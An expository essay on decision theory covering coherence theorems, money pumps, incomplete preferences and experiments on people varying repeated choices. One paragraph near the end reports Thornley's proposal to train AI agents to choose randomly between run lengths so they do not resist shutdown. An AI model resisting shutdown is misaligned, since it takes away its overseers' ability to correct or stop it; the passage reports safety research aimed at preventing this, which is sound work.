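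The starlings that preferred whichever food source they had used when hungrier may be following a rule of this kind. *The evolution of decision rules in complex environments*, by Fawcett, Fallenstein and colleagues, discusses evolutionary simulations in which such a preference is useful. The simulated environment changes slowly between rich and poor conditions, which the animal can't perceive directly, and the best food source differs between the two. Low energy reserves are a sign of poor conditions, when choosing correctly matters most, so an animal does well to learn more strongly from food it gets when its reserves are low. In a laboratory, where the experimenter decides how hungry the bird is, the same rule can lead it to prefer a source that is no better than the other.

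### Maximising fitness without ranking the options

An animal that maximises a single quantity need not have an order of preference in each state. Trimmer (2013) showed this using models of state-dependent behaviour in *Optimal behaviour can violate the principle of regularity*. *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* describes two of these models, in which an animal chooses which herd of prey to attack. Even a herd that the animal never chooses can affect which of the others it should attack.

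Suppose a predator has two days to hunt before winter and must make one kill to leave any offspring. It stops hunting once it has made a kill. The herds nearby on the first day will still be there on the second.

| Herd | Chance of a kill | Offspring after a kill | Average from one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 10 | 8 |
| B | 0.5 | 11 | 5.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 30 | 3 |

On the second day, the predator should attack whichever available herd gives the highest average number of offspring, F. On the first day, attacking a herd with a chance q of a kill worth w offspring gives an average of qw + (1 − q)F, because the predator can try again on the second day if it fails.

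| Herds nearby | A first | B first | C first | Best first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 9.6 | 9.5 | – | A |
| B, C | – | 8.25 | 7.95 | B |
| A, C | 9.6 | – | 10.2 | C |
| A, B, C | 9.6 | 9.5 | 10.2 | C |

The predator should choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. It should also switch from B to C when A is added, which violates regularity, even though it doesn't attack A on the first day. Herd A is a good fallback, so when it is nearby the predator loses little by failing on the first day and can risk trying for C.

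This predator always does the same thing in the same state, and all its choices serve one quantity, but no order of preference over the herds fits its first-day choices. A single quantity across states therefore doesn't guarantee an order of preference over the options within each state. The predator's choices instead fit a ranking of plans, and it follows the best plan that the nearby herds allow. "Attack C, then A if that fails" is worth 10.2, and "attack A on both days" is worth 9.6. Fawcett and colleagues make the same point more generally, noting that the axioms of rational choice apply to one-off choices, which can include a choice between whole decision rules, whereas an experimenter sees single steps in a lifelong sequence.

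McNamara, Trimmer and Houston (2014), in *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour*, found a similar cycle without relying on a change in the animal's state. Their animal maximises its long-term rate of energy gain. Its current options are a sign of what it will find soon, and at least one takes a different amount of time to handle. If such an animal should take an orange over a banana, and a banana over an apple, it doesn't follow that it should take an orange over an apple. The university's account compares the animal to a small property developer who renovates one house at a time. A third house on the market can change which of the first two is the better purchase, because the houses take different amounts of time to finish.

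These models show that an animal can violate regularity or transitivity and still maximise fitness, but they don't show that the violations researchers have observed benefit the animals. In most experiments the current options don't predict future ones, so at best the animal is following a rule that would have increased its fitness in the wild. Fawcett and colleagues acknowledge that one evolutionary explanation doesn't exclude others, and they suggest testing theirs by comparing species. The effects should be strongest in species whose food is patchy and short-lived, such as fruit and nectar eaters, and weaker in grazing animals.

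### Values placed only on where the agent ends up

With the vole and the predator, we started from a quantity and worked out the choices. In 2024, the agent theorists John Wentworth and David Lorell started from the choices instead. They asked which policies could be the best way to reach valuable final states, for at least one way of assigning values to those states.

In this setting, the agent makes a fixed number of choices, and each choice determines the next state with certainty. A policy may depend on the current state and on how many steps remain. Only the final state matters, and each final state Z has a value v(Z). A policy is optimal if, from every state at every step, it leads to a final state at least as valuable as any other the agent could still reach. Every policy is optimal if all final states have the same value, so the question is whether a given policy is also optimal for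 some values that are not all equal.

Suppose we draw an arrow from final state X to final state Y whenever there is a state from which the agent could reach either one and the policy leads to X. If we can follow arrows from every final state to every other, the policy is optimal only when all final states have equal value. Otherwise, it is also optimal for some unequal values.

To prove this, suppose first that the policy is optimal. Then v(X) ≥ v(Y) for every arrow from X to Y, since otherwise the agent should have gone to Y instead of X. Conversely, if v(X) ≥ v(Y) for every arrow, the agent never ends in a worse final state than one it could have reached, so the policy is optimal.

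Suppose we can get from every final state to every other by following the arrows. A path from X to Y gives v(X) ≥ v(Y), and a path back gives v(Y) ≥ v(X), so all the values are equal.

Now suppose that no route leads from some X to some Y. Give the value 0 to X and to every final state we can reach from X, and the value 1 to every other final state, including Y. No arrow leads from a state worth 0 to a state worth 1, because we could then reach the second state from X too, and it would be worth 0. So v is at least as high at the start of every arrow as at its end, and the policy is optimal for values that aren't all equal.

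Wentworth and Lorell's main example is a policy of staying put. Suppose an animal can move between any two of three rooms at every step, but always stays where it is. In the nut room, it could move to the melon room but doesn't, so there is an arrow from nuts to melon. By the same reasoning, there is an arrow from each room to each of the others, so all three rooms must have the same value. If the animal always started in the nut room, we could explain its behaviour by saying it likes nuts. The difficulty arises because the policy has to be optimal from every room, including rooms the animal may never enter.

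Other policies force only some of the values to be equal. Suppose the animal has one move left and is standing at one of three doors.

| Door | Rooms it can reach | Room it enters |
|---|---|---|
| Front | nuts, grain | nuts |
| Side | nuts, grain | grain |
| Back | nuts, grain, melon | nuts |

The front door gives an arrow from nuts to grain, and the side door gives one from grain to nuts, so those two rooms must be equally valuable. The back door adds an arrow from nuts to melon, but no arrow leaves melon. The policy is therefore optimal if nuts and grain are worth 1 and melon is worth 0. If a fourth door led to nuts or melon, and the animal chose melon there, all three values would have to be equal.

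Both of these animals are state-consistent, since they always do the same thing in the same room. In each state, their choice also fits some order of preference. The animal that stays put always ranks its current room first. But the only single quantity defined over the rooms that accounts for its behavior is one that gives them all the same value.

The result also holds approximately. If the policy may fall short of the best reachable value by up to 0.1, each arrow means only that v(X) ≥ v(Y) − 0.1. At the front and side doors, the values of nuts and grain can then differ by at most 0.1. Longer routes allow larger differences, because the shortfalls add up.

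The assumption that only the final state has value is important. If earlier steps could also bring rewards, we could reward whatever the policy does, as with the function made of ones and zeros, and every policy would be optimal. Wentworth and Lorell accept this. They think coherence is a meaningful idea when an agent acts for a distant goal, because many of its choices then don't matter in themselves.

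Including the history of the agent's choices in the final state causes a similar problem. If we record which door the animal used, "nuts through the front door" and "nuts through the side door" are different final states. The animal at the front door can't reach grain through the side door, so its choices at the two doors no longer conflict.

If every state records the whole history, the theorem no longer rules out any policy. Only one path then leads to each final state. We can rank final states by the earliest step on their paths from which the policy would lead to them, giving higher values to those with earlier steps. Wherever the agent is, the policy leads to a final state whose step is the present one or an earlier one. Any other final state the agent could still reach has a later step, because the policy is currently heading elsewhere. So the policy always leads to the most valuable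 final state available. As with the earlier attempts to save alpha, we need an independent reason to think the door matters to the animal.

### Does failing to maximise cost the agent anything?

Unlike Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, the more familiar argument involves someone taking advantage of the agent. It uses a *money pump*, a series of trades, each of which the agent accepts, that leaves the agent worse off than when it started. The swaps that Raiffa's estate agent sold to Mr Jones are an example.

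The keeper could do the same to the second animal, whose choices form a cycle. Suppose it has some nuts and will give up a crumb to swap its food for one it prefers. It swaps nuts for melon, melon for grain, and grain for nuts, and ends up with its original food minus three crumbs. If losing the crumbs doesn't make it noticeably hungrier, it is back in the same state. Because it is state-consistent, it will make the same trades again and lose three more crumbs.

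Such losses might matter even without a trader. *Agency and Coherence*, a self-described speculative essay, describes hypothetical creatures that copy themselves and have random reflexes for changing their surroundings. Some turn one situation into a second, the second into a third, and the third back into the first. Creatures that avoid such loops will reach useful situations more reliably, so they will leave more copies, and they may then start to exploit the others. One reader objected that avoiding waste can take time, so a quicker creature that sometimes goes wrong may still do better. The argument also applies only to loops that leave the creature worse off.

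Yudkowsky makes a much stronger claim about agents that violate the axioms of expected utility. He and other writers on AI safety have often based it on "coherence theorems", which are supposed to show that such agents risk following a *dominated strategy*, one that is worse than some available alternative in at least one respect the agent cares about and better in none. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no such theorems exist.

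Thornley reviewed the theorems that people usually cite. The theorem of von Neumann and Morgenstern doesn't deal with dominated strategies, and neither do similar theorems by Leonard Savage and by Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey. *Dutch book* arguments show that someone with incoherent degrees of belief will accept bets that are certain to lose money, but these arguments place no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem, from statistics, does deal with dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent has complete and transitive preferences.

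Completeness matters most here. It fails when an agent neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them, which Thornley calls a preferential gap. Suppose someone is offered either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and prefers neither. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her choose it. With a preferential gap, she may still prefer neither, even though she prefers the egg with a dollar to the egg alone.

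The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a money pump for such people. The woman begins with the egg and the dollar. She may trade them for the album, since she doesn't prefer what she is giving up, and may then trade the album for the egg alone for the same reason, losing a dollar for nothing. But her preferences don't force her to make both trades. Thornley points out that she can avoid the loss by never taking anything worse than an option she has already turned down.

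He also shows that this rule never makes her act against her preferences, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, she knows which trades are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. At least one of them is not worse than A, or she wouldn't have turned A down. If B is worse than A, the rule requires her to take C. That would go against her preferences only if C were worse than B. But then, by transitivity, B and C would both be worse than A, which we have ruled out.

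The rule does require her to remember what she turned down. If she has the album because she gave up the egg and the dollar, she must refuse to trade it for the egg alone. If she found the album in the attic, she may make that trade. An observer who describes her state only by what she owns could therefore mistake a sensible precaution for inconsistency.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson published money-pump arguments for all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms in 2022. His arguments for three of them assume the fourth, completeness, so Thornley concluded that they don't support those three axioms if completeness is in doubt.

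Shah replied that every theorem has assumptions, and offered a small coherence theorem. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any situation to any other, and never loses money on a round trip. If it would pay to move from the first situation to the second, and from the second to the third, then it would have to be paid to move from the third back to the first, or it would lose money on the round trip. Thornley agreed that this is a theorem, but said that it only rules out cycles and doesn't show that the agent maximises expected utility. Shah noted that the theorem assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every move.

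Shah and Thornley eventually agreed about what the theorems establish. Shah thought readers don't expect an informal description of a theorem to list every assumption, and that he had already criticised the assumption that an agent must have preferences. Thornley thought the omission had misled people. Thornley's substantive point seems correct, because avoiding losses leads to a single quantity only if we assume completeness or something like it.

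For example, suppose the woman with the egg faces three final choices, each between two things. She takes the album over the egg with a dollar, the egg alone over the album, and the egg with a dollar over the egg alone. These choices form a loop, so under Wentworth and Lorell's theorem all three results must have the same value. So no useful quantity defined over the results explains her choices. But she never ends up with the egg alone when she could have had the dollar as well, and she has lost nothing by her own standards.

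### Utility that depends on the state of the world

To interpret the animal's choice between levers, the keeper had to know how likely the animal thought it was to wake up hungry. Otherwise, the keeper couldn't tell whether it chose melon because it expected to be thirsty or because melon would matter a great deal to it if it were thirsty. The same problem arises whenever the value of an outcome depends on a state of the world, such as the weather.

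Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) sets out the standard theory of choice without known probabilities. In this theory, an act assigns a consequence to each state of the world. Preferences between acts that satisfy Savage's axioms determine both a utility function and the agent's probabilities for the states. But the probabilities are unique only if we assume that each consequence has the same utility in every state.

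Suppose it will either rain or stay dry, and an act f gives f₁ if it rains and f₂ if it stays dry. One observer thinks the agent gives each state a probability of 1/2 and has utilities u₁ and u₂. Another thinks the probabilities are 1/4 and 3/4, and the utilities are 2u₁ and (2/3)u₂. They calculate the same expected utility for every act:

½u₁(f₁) + ½u₂(f₂) = ¼ · 2u₁(f₁) + ¾ · ⅔u₂(f₂).

If someone is indifferent between winning $100 if it rains and winning $100 if it doesn't, she may think the two equally likely and value the money equally in both. Or she may think the chance of rain is one in four but find money three times as useful when it rains. These two explanations agree about every choice between acts, so no such choice can settle which of them is right.

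In 1971 the economist Robert Aumann raised this problem in a letter to Savage, using the example of a man whose wife is about to have a dangerous operation. Even if the man thinks she is as likely to die as to live, he may prefer to bet on her survival, because money would mean little to him without her. Savage admitted that the difficulty was serious, but was willing to accept it until someone found a better theory.

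Treating "$100 with his wife alive" and "$100 without her" as different consequences would require the man to have preferences about acts that give him $100 with his wife alive in the state where she dies, because Savage's theory allows any consequence in any state. This is like asking Maurice whether he would stay at home instead of going to Rome when Rome isn't available.

The economist Jacques Drèze used the fact that people can sometimes influence which state occurs. Suppose the man can hire a better surgeon, which he believes would raise his wife's chance of survival from 0.5 to 0.6. To reproduce his choices with different probabilities, an observer could halve the probability of survival and multiply the probability of death by 3/2, adjusting the utilities to compensate. With the original surgeon, this turns 0.5 and 0.5 into 0.25 and 0.75, but with the better surgeon it turns 0.6 and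 0.4 into 0.3 and 0.6, which add up to only 0.9. The only such rescaling that works for both surgeons leaves the probabilities unchanged. An observer can therefore separate the man's beliefs from his utilities by using his choice of surgeon as well as his choices between bets.

In 1983, Edi Karni, David Schmeidler and Karl Vind instead supplemented the agent's actual preferences with its preferences in hypothetical cases where the probabilities of the states are given. Knowing these probabilities, the observer can infer from the hypothetical choices how utility differs between states, and can then work out the agent's real beliefs from its actual choices. This method depends on people knowing what they would choose in situations they aren't in. The keeper can't ask an animal about hypothetical cases, but could arrange for it to wake up hungry on three mornings out of four until it learns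 what to expect.

More recently, the economist Jay Lu showed in *Bayesian Identification* (2019) how an observer can infer an agent's beliefs from the way its choices vary as it receives information. Suppose the agent sees a weather forecast that is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not it rains, and takes one option after a forecast of rain and another after a forecast of dry weather. If rain has a probability of 1/2, the agent will see a forecast of rain half the time. If rain has a probability of 1/4, it will see one 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 35 per cent of the time. An observer who knows how reliable the forecasts are can tell the two cases apart by counting how often the agent takes each option, even without seeing the forecasts. Lu also showed that the observer doesn't need to know their reliability if they can compare the agent's choices under two sources of information, one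 strictly more informative than the other. Both methods assume that the agent's expectations are accurate. If it rains half the time but the agent believes the chance is 1/4, an observer who counts its choices will find the real frequency of rain instead of the agent's belief, and so misjudge how much the agent values money in each state.

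## May a rational agent choose differently when nothing has changed?

Suppose the keeper puts out two bowls with equal amounts of the same nuts, at equal distances from a hungry animal. The animal eats from the left bowl on Monday and the right bowl on Tuesday. If the menu and the state were the same on both days, the animal isn't state-consistent, because the cell of its table for that menu and state needs two entries. But it doesn't seem to have made a mistake. If each bowl has a utility of 3, the animal chose an option with the highest utility both times.

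An agent that maximises utility has to take something from its permissible set, which here is

C(m, s) = {x in m : u(x, s) ≥ u(y, s) for every y in m}.

The menu and the state determine which options are permissible, but they determine the choice only if just one option is permissible. If several are, the agent can choose any of them each time it faces the same menu in the same state.

A record of choices is a poor test of this requirement because it doesn't show which other options would have satisfied the agent. People are easier to test because an experimenter can ask them to mark every option they would be happy with, then give them one of those at random.

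### A best policy that repeats its choices

Breaking ties differently on different days does no harm later in a Markov decision process, provided that there are finitely many states and options, the agent can see which state it is in, and the discount factor γ is below 1. Under these conditions, there is also always an optimal policy that takes the same option every time the agent is in a given state.

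To see why, let V*(s) be the highest expected total of discounted rewards that the agent can get from state s, and let

Q(s, x) = E[R + γV*(s′) | s, x]

be the value of taking x now and doing as well as possible from then on. V*(s) is the largest of these values. Now pick one option with the highest Q in each state, and let π be the policy that always takes it. An agent that follows π for n steps, and then does as well as possible, gets V*(s), because none of those steps falls short of the best. Whatever comes after the first n steps contributes at most γⁿ times a fixed number, which shrinks to nothing as n grows. Following π for ever is therefore worth V*(s) as well.

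The argument requires π to take a best option at every step, but not to take the same one each time. An agent that alternates between the best options, or chooses among them at random, also gets V*(s). Suppose two short paths lead to food worth 10 one step later, and a long path leads to it two steps later. If γ is 0.9, each short path is worth 9 and the long one 8.1. An animal that switches between the short paths gets 9 every time, just as it would if it always took the same one. An animal that always took the long path would be just as consistent but would get only 8.1.

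So an agent never has to vary its choices in the same state to do as well as possible, and it may vary them only among the best options. This makes it easier to search for a good policy. With ten states and three options in each, only 3¹⁰ = 59,049 policies always choose the same option in the same state. The result can fail when its conditions don't hold. If the options are all the numbers below 1 and the reward is the number chosen, there is no best option to repeat. Repeating can also do worse than varying when the agent can't tell its states apart, or when an opponent can predict what it will do.

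### Picking a can of soup

In 1977 the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing. Sunstein, in *Picking vs. Choosing*, credits them with changing how he thinks about rationality. In their terms, a person *chooses* when her preferences determine which option she takes, and *picks* when she wants one of the options but has no preference about which. A shopper facing identical soup cans has a reason to take a can, but no reason to take one rather than another. If she refused to move until she found such a reason, she would be like Buridan's ass, the donkey in an old puzzle that starves between two equal piles of hay.

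In *The Concept of Picking*, Stone distinguishes picking from following a hunch, giving in to a brute desire, and letting a coin decide. Stone concludes that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. The shopper can justify taking a can from the left by saying that any can would do, and the same justification covers taking one from the right next week. If someone told her that rationality required the left again, she could fairly ask what was better about the left.

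Something must still cause her hand to go one way, perhaps the angle of her trolley. If an observer counted that angle as part of her state, her choices might turn out to be perfectly state-consistent. We would learn about her muscles and attention, but she would have been no less rational if the angle had made no difference.

### When neither option is better and they aren't equal

The woman who preferred neither the Fabergé egg nor her wedding album wasn't indifferent between them, because adding a dollar to the egg didn't make her prefer it. The philosopher Joseph Raz treated this pattern as the mark of incommensurable options in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Ruth Chang, whose money pump used the same pattern, calls the reasoning the *small-improvement argument*. It shows that no assignment of numbers fits the woman's judgements, since the egg's number couldn't be above, below or equal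 to the album's.

Philosophers disagree about what such judgements mean. Raz thought that neither option was better and that they weren't equal either, so they couldn't be compared. Chang thinks that some options are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. Broome suggests that it may be vague which is better. Or one may be better and the woman doesn't know which. In that case she will sometimes take the worse one if she keeps varying her choice, although she can't be blamed for it.

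The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains why people disagree about whether rationality excludes such gaps in an agent's preferences. If a preference is just a disposition to choose, there can't be a gap, because the agent has to choose something. Most philosophers consider a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and many of them think rationality governs the judgements people make but doesn't require a judgement about every pair of options.

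Savage suggested detecting real ties by adding a small bonus to one option. If the shopper is indifferent between the cans, taping a penny to one should make her take that can every time. If she still varies her choice, she wasn't indifferent, or she hasn't noticed the penny.

### Changing plans

The difference between a tie and a gap matters when switching costs money. The philosopher Michael Bratman discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who can either stay with his mother in occupied France or leave to join the Free French. The student finds the two options incomparable. Suppose he has 200 francs and each change of plan costs him 50 in fares. He leaves home, comes back, leaves and comes back again. He is now at home with no money, which is clearly worse than having stayed there with 200 francs. But none of his changes went against his preferences, because 50 francs is too little to settle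 a choice between his mother and his country.

If he had been indifferent, the fare would have made staying better than leaving once he was at home, and he would have stayed. An indifferent agent that counts all the costs of an option can switch only when switching is free, whereas an agent with preferential gaps can switch even when it has to pay.

State-consistency doesn't provide it either. The rule "leave when at home, return when away" assigns exactly one choice to each state, and a student who follows it wastes his money as fast as possible. If he tossed a coin before each of the four decisions, he would break state-consistency but spend only 100 francs on average.

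Bratman calls this kind of switching "brute shuffling". He thinks someone who has settled on a plan shouldn't drop it when his view of the alternatives hasn't changed, because governing one's own life involves some stability over time. Brian Hedden rejects such requirements in *Time-Slice Rationality* (2015). He holds that what it is rational for a person to do now depends only on the person's present attitudes. Past plans matter only through the person's present beliefs and desires, much as someone else's plans would. Part of his case is that we shouldn't have to solve puzzles about personal identity, such as whether someone survives being duplicated, to say what it is rational for that person to do.

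On Hedden's view, the student's last trip home was permissible if at that moment he preferred neither option to the other. The four trips together were still a waste, but two people who each act sensibly sometimes produce a wasteful result too. Hedden can add that the student had a reason to prevent the waste at the outset, when he could foresee it and preferred sticking to either plan over switching between them. That seems to be the right advice, although it won't help a student who had no way to commit himself to a plan.

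Neither philosopher gives a reason to accept state-consistency as a general requirement. Hedden's view leaves the student free to take either option each time. Bratman asks him to keep the plan he adopted, but the student could have adopted either plan, and adopting one changed his state.

*Randomization vs. Selection* concludes that an agent that always randomises between incomparable options may make a series of decisions that loses money, and that it can avoid the loss by deliberately selecting one. Suppose the woman choosing between the egg and the album tosses a coin whenever she lacks a preference. Half the time she trades the egg and dollar for the album, and half of those times she then trades the album for the egg alone, so she has a one in four chance of ending up a dollar poorer.

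But if she always takes the album over the egg with a dollar, and always takes the egg alone over the album, she is certain to lose the dollar, even though she selects deliberately and makes the same choices each time. Her selections have to fit some order of preference that agrees with the preferences she already has, such as the album first, then the egg with a dollar, then the egg alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in requiring that incomplete preferences could be completed in such a way, though the agent doesn't have to complete them. Thornley's rule of never taking anything worse than an option already turned down also works, and it would have kept the student from going home with 100 francs after turning down the chance to go home with 200.

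Thornley has since proposed building random choice into AI agents so that they don't resist being shut down. His agents would have preferences between courses of events in which they run for the same length of time, but not between courses of different lengths. They would choose randomly between different lengths, and wouldn't give up anything to make a longer or shorter run more likely. To train them, he would reduce the reward for repeatedly choosing the same length. He would also hide the agent's earlier choices from it, because in a fully observed process an agent could always do as well as possible by choosing the same option whenever it was in the same state. Thornley's agents would violate state-consistency by design. He replies to the worry about money pumps that the agents could make a plan and keep to it. He adds that whether philosophers would call this rational matters little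 for his purpose.

### Asking the same question again

People's choices vary even when no one has trained them to vary. Moscati's *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s* describes how Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee relied on this variation in 1949, when they tried to measure the utility of money at Harvard. Ten undergraduates and five members of the Massachusetts National Guard repeatedly accepted or refused gambles on a roll of five dice. Those who accepted lost 5 cents if they failed to beat a given poker hand, and won between 2.5 cents and $5.07 if they succeeded.

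Mosteller and Nogee counted a person as indifferent to a gamble if he accepted it half the time. They set the utility of no change at 0 and of losing 5 cents at −1. If a gamble offered a one in three chance of winning M dollars and a two in three chance of losing 5 cents, and someone accepted it half the time, then ⅓u(M) − ⅔ = 0, so u(M) = 2. They could draw a utility curve for everyone except one student, whose choices were too erratic.

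*Measuring Utility by a Single-Response Sequential Method* (1964) states the assumption that, under identical conditions, people take the better option more than half the time and take each option half the time when they are indifferent. But indifference doesn't imply an even split. A guardsman who was indifferent between accepting and refusing a gamble, but always accepted out of habit, would appear to prefer accepting. And someone who accepts half the time may have a definite preference on each occasion, depending on his mood.

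Later experimenters also found that people changed their answers. In *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, Hey and Orme (1994) asked subjects the same 100 questions about pairs of gambles on two occasions. They wanted to know whether expected utility or one of its rivals fitted the answers best, and they treated the variation as noise around a stable preference.

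But there are at least three ways to explain it. In the first, the person makes errors. The drift diffusion model, which psychologists use for quick decisions, represents the evidence a person has gathered in favour of p over q after t moments as

X(t) = X(t − 1) + α[u(p) − u(q)] + ε(t),

where α is a positive constant and ε(t) is random noise. She takes p if X rises to some threshold b, and q if it falls to −b. Usually she ends up with the better option, but sometimes the noise carries her to the wrong threshold first. In that case she has one permissible option and fails to take it, so her varying choices are a defect by her own standards.

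The second explanation is that something does change. *Random utility* models assume that the person maximises a utility function on every occasion, but that the function varies with influences the observer can't see, such as mood or information. These influences are the hidden state that might explain some of the apparent inconsistencies of animals. If we could include them in the person's state, she might turn out to be state-consistent.

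The third explanation is that people vary their answers on purpose.

### Telling people that the question will come back

In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization* (2015; journal version 2017), Agranov and Ortoleva designed an experiment to separate these explanations. Eighty undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles, chose between pairs of lotteries, each with four equally likely prizes. In the first part, each of ten questions came up four times, far apart and without warning that they would repeat. On one of the four occasions, the students could also pay 5 cents to let a simulated coin decide. In a later part, seven of the questions came up three times in a row, which the students knew in advance.

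Only one randomly selected round from the two parts counted for payment, so nobody could collect a mix of prizes by varying their answers. The explanations then lead to different predictions, assuming that people don't re-evaluate the lotteries when they know they are seeing the same question again, and that their utility doesn't change in the few seconds between repetitions.

| Explanation | Repetitions far apart | Announced repetitions in a row | Paying for the coin |
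|---|---|---|---|
| Error | answers vary | answers stay the same | possible |
| Changing utility | answers vary | answers stay the same | never |
| Deliberate randomisation | answers vary | answers vary | possible |

When the repetitions were far apart, 90 per cent of the students changed their answer to at least one question, and 71 per cent still did when the repetitions were in a row. Forty-nine of the 80 students varied their answers in both parts in the way deliberate randomisation would predict, 18 varied them only when the repetitions were far apart, and five never varied them.

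These figures count everyone who changed at least one answer, so they overstate how erratic the choices were. Almost all the variation came from four questions in which neither lottery was clearly better, and almost nobody varied their answers when one was obviously better. In one of the four, students chose between a lottery that paid $3.85 with a probability of one quarter and $1.90 otherwise, and a lottery with equal chances of $4.70 and 80 cents. The share of students who varied their answers on these four questions ranged from 33 to 51 per cent, depending on the question and the part of the experiment.

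Indifference doesn't explain this pattern well. It requires two utilities to be exactly equal, which should be rare, and differences in expected utility did little to predict which answers would vary. The students also weren't gradually discovering what they liked, since most were still varying their answers near the end. In a questionnaire afterwards, 79 per cent of those who had given different answers to the same question in a row said they had done so deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify.

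Paying for the coin is the most direct evidence, because it is itself a choice. Someone maximising expected utility at that moment would never pay, because a toss between A and B is worth ½U(A) + ½U(B), which can't exceed the larger of U(A) and U(B). Twenty-nine per cent of the students paid at least once, far fewer than the 71 per cent who varied their answers in a row, although people who can randomise in their heads don't need to buy a coin. For those who varied their answers but never paid, the case for deliberate randomisation depends on their own accounts and on the assumption that their utility stayed fixed. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that a random utility model could fit their data if preferences change even between consecutive repetitions. Announcing the same question three times may also have led some students to think that three identical answers weren't wanted.

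In short follow-up experiments, half the subjects varied their answers when the prizes were ten times as large. So did 34 per cent when the choice was about when to receive money, and 42 per cent when it was about how to divide money among participants. In *Ranges of Randomization* (2023), Agranov and Ortoleva made one alternative gradually better while keeping the other the same, and let people mix the two at every stage. Most people mixed in most of the questions, over a wide range of values. This is Savage's test for ties on a larger scale, and the result is what we would expect from people who have preferential gaps or who positively like mixtures.

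### Why anyone would want a mixture

Preferring a coin toss between two options to either option itself conflicts with von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom. The students who varied their answers were also more likely to violate expected utility in a separate set of problems.

One model that allows for hedging assumes that a person has several utility functions and judges each lottery by the least favourable one. Agranov and Ortoleva state the model in amounts of money, but the example here uses simple scores. Suppose a woman choosing among three jobs scores each one both as a parent and as someone with a career, and goes by the lower score.

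| Option | As a parent | As someone with a career | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 |

If only A and C are available, she takes C, because any mixture with A brings the career score below 5. If B is also available, she can toss a coin between A and B, which averages 7 on both scores and is better than C. Adding B therefore raises the probability that she takes A from 0 to ½, which violates regularity.

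A random utility model can't produce this result. The changing utility function acts like an animal's hidden state, which can't cause violations of regularity unless the menu affects it. With four or more options, random utility imposes further conditions. Experimenters can therefore use regularity to test whether a utility function that changes independently of the menu explains a person's varying choices. Agranov and Ortoleva had to rely on timing instead, because the main questions in their experiment always offered two lotteries.

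If someone randomises deliberately because she wants the mixture, we can say that she makes the same choice every time, which is to mix, and that the coin picks the answer. If she mixes instead by answering A first and B second, her state has changed between the two answers, because she remembers having answered A. A rule such as "give the answer I didn't give last time" is state-consistent once that memory is part of the state. The keeper similarly added the morning's food to the evening state to express a varied diet as a reward. Here, though, only the memory has changed, since only one round counts and the first answer doesn't affect the value of the second.

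### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, repeated the experiment with 109 students in Rome and a new set of lotteries. They compared each answer with the student's first answer to the same question. When the repetitions were far apart, 34.3 per cent of answers differed on the easier questions and 38.4 per cent on the harder ones. When the repetitions were in a row, 20.4 and 27.1 per cent differed. They attribute this drop to fewer lapses of attention or memory, and most of the remaining differences to strategy. Their statistical model makes this explanation a little less clear, because it shows no drop when repetitions were in a row once it allows for other influences.

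Unlike Agranov and Ortoleva, Manghi and colleagues found that difficulty barely predicted whether people varied their answers. The two experiments may not disagree, because their easy questions were different. One of the easy Italian questions offered a 37.5 per cent chance of 10 or a 12.5 per cent chance of 30, which have the same expected value, and only about 71 per cent of people in a pilot study chose the first. When one lottery was better in every respect, the Italian students, like Agranov and Ortoleva's subjects, hardly varied their answers. They varied them most when they chose the lottery with the better chance of the top prize and its other features were less attractive. Manghi and colleagues suggest that people occasionally try for the big prize when no single feature decides the choice.

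People's answers show similar variation when no money is at stake. In *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) asked people the same two-option question twice in one survey, with several other questions in between. The repeated questions were mostly about candidates or policies. On average across 53 surveys, 23.0 per cent of people gave a different answer the second time. Rewording four questions to follow better survey practice made no significant difference, and Jenke and King conclude that much of the variation comes from the people rather than the questions.

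If a person gives one of two answers with probability p each time, independently, the chance that her two answers differ is 2p(1 − p). A rate of 23 per cent would result if everyone gave their usual answer about 87 per cent of the time. It would also result if 46 per cent of people tossed a coin each time and the rest always gave the same answer. We can't tell from the average alone which of these populations we have.

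Jenke and King also tried to remove any doubt about which option was better. In one survey, they told people that there was a three in four chance that candidate A was better for them and the country, and asked for a vote in each of four offices. Someone who wants to be right as often as possible should vote for A every time, and can expect to be right 75 per cent of the time. But 45 per cent of people didn't answer as if they were following a fixed rule of this sort, and across eight such experiments the share ranged from 45 to 66 per cent. Jenke and King think that many of them were *probability matching*, which means choosing each option as often as it is likely to be right. A person who does this is right only

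0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5 per cent

of the time. If that was their aim, varying their votes was a mistake, since A was the only permissible choice. Some of them may have had a different aim, though. A voter who thinks that the same unknown fact makes A right or wrong for all four offices might divide her votes to avoid being wrong about every one.

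## When is it better to randomise than to repeat a choice?

Repeating a choice can be the worst thing to do against an opponent who gains by guessing it correctly. The voters in Jenke and King's experiments had no such opponent.

The standard example is *matching pennies*. Ann and Bob each show one side of a coin at the same moment. Ann wins a penny from Bob if the sides match, and Bob wins one from Ann if they differ. If Ann always shows heads, Bob will notice, show tails and win every round. Alternating heads and tails doesn't help her for long, because Bob can notice that too.

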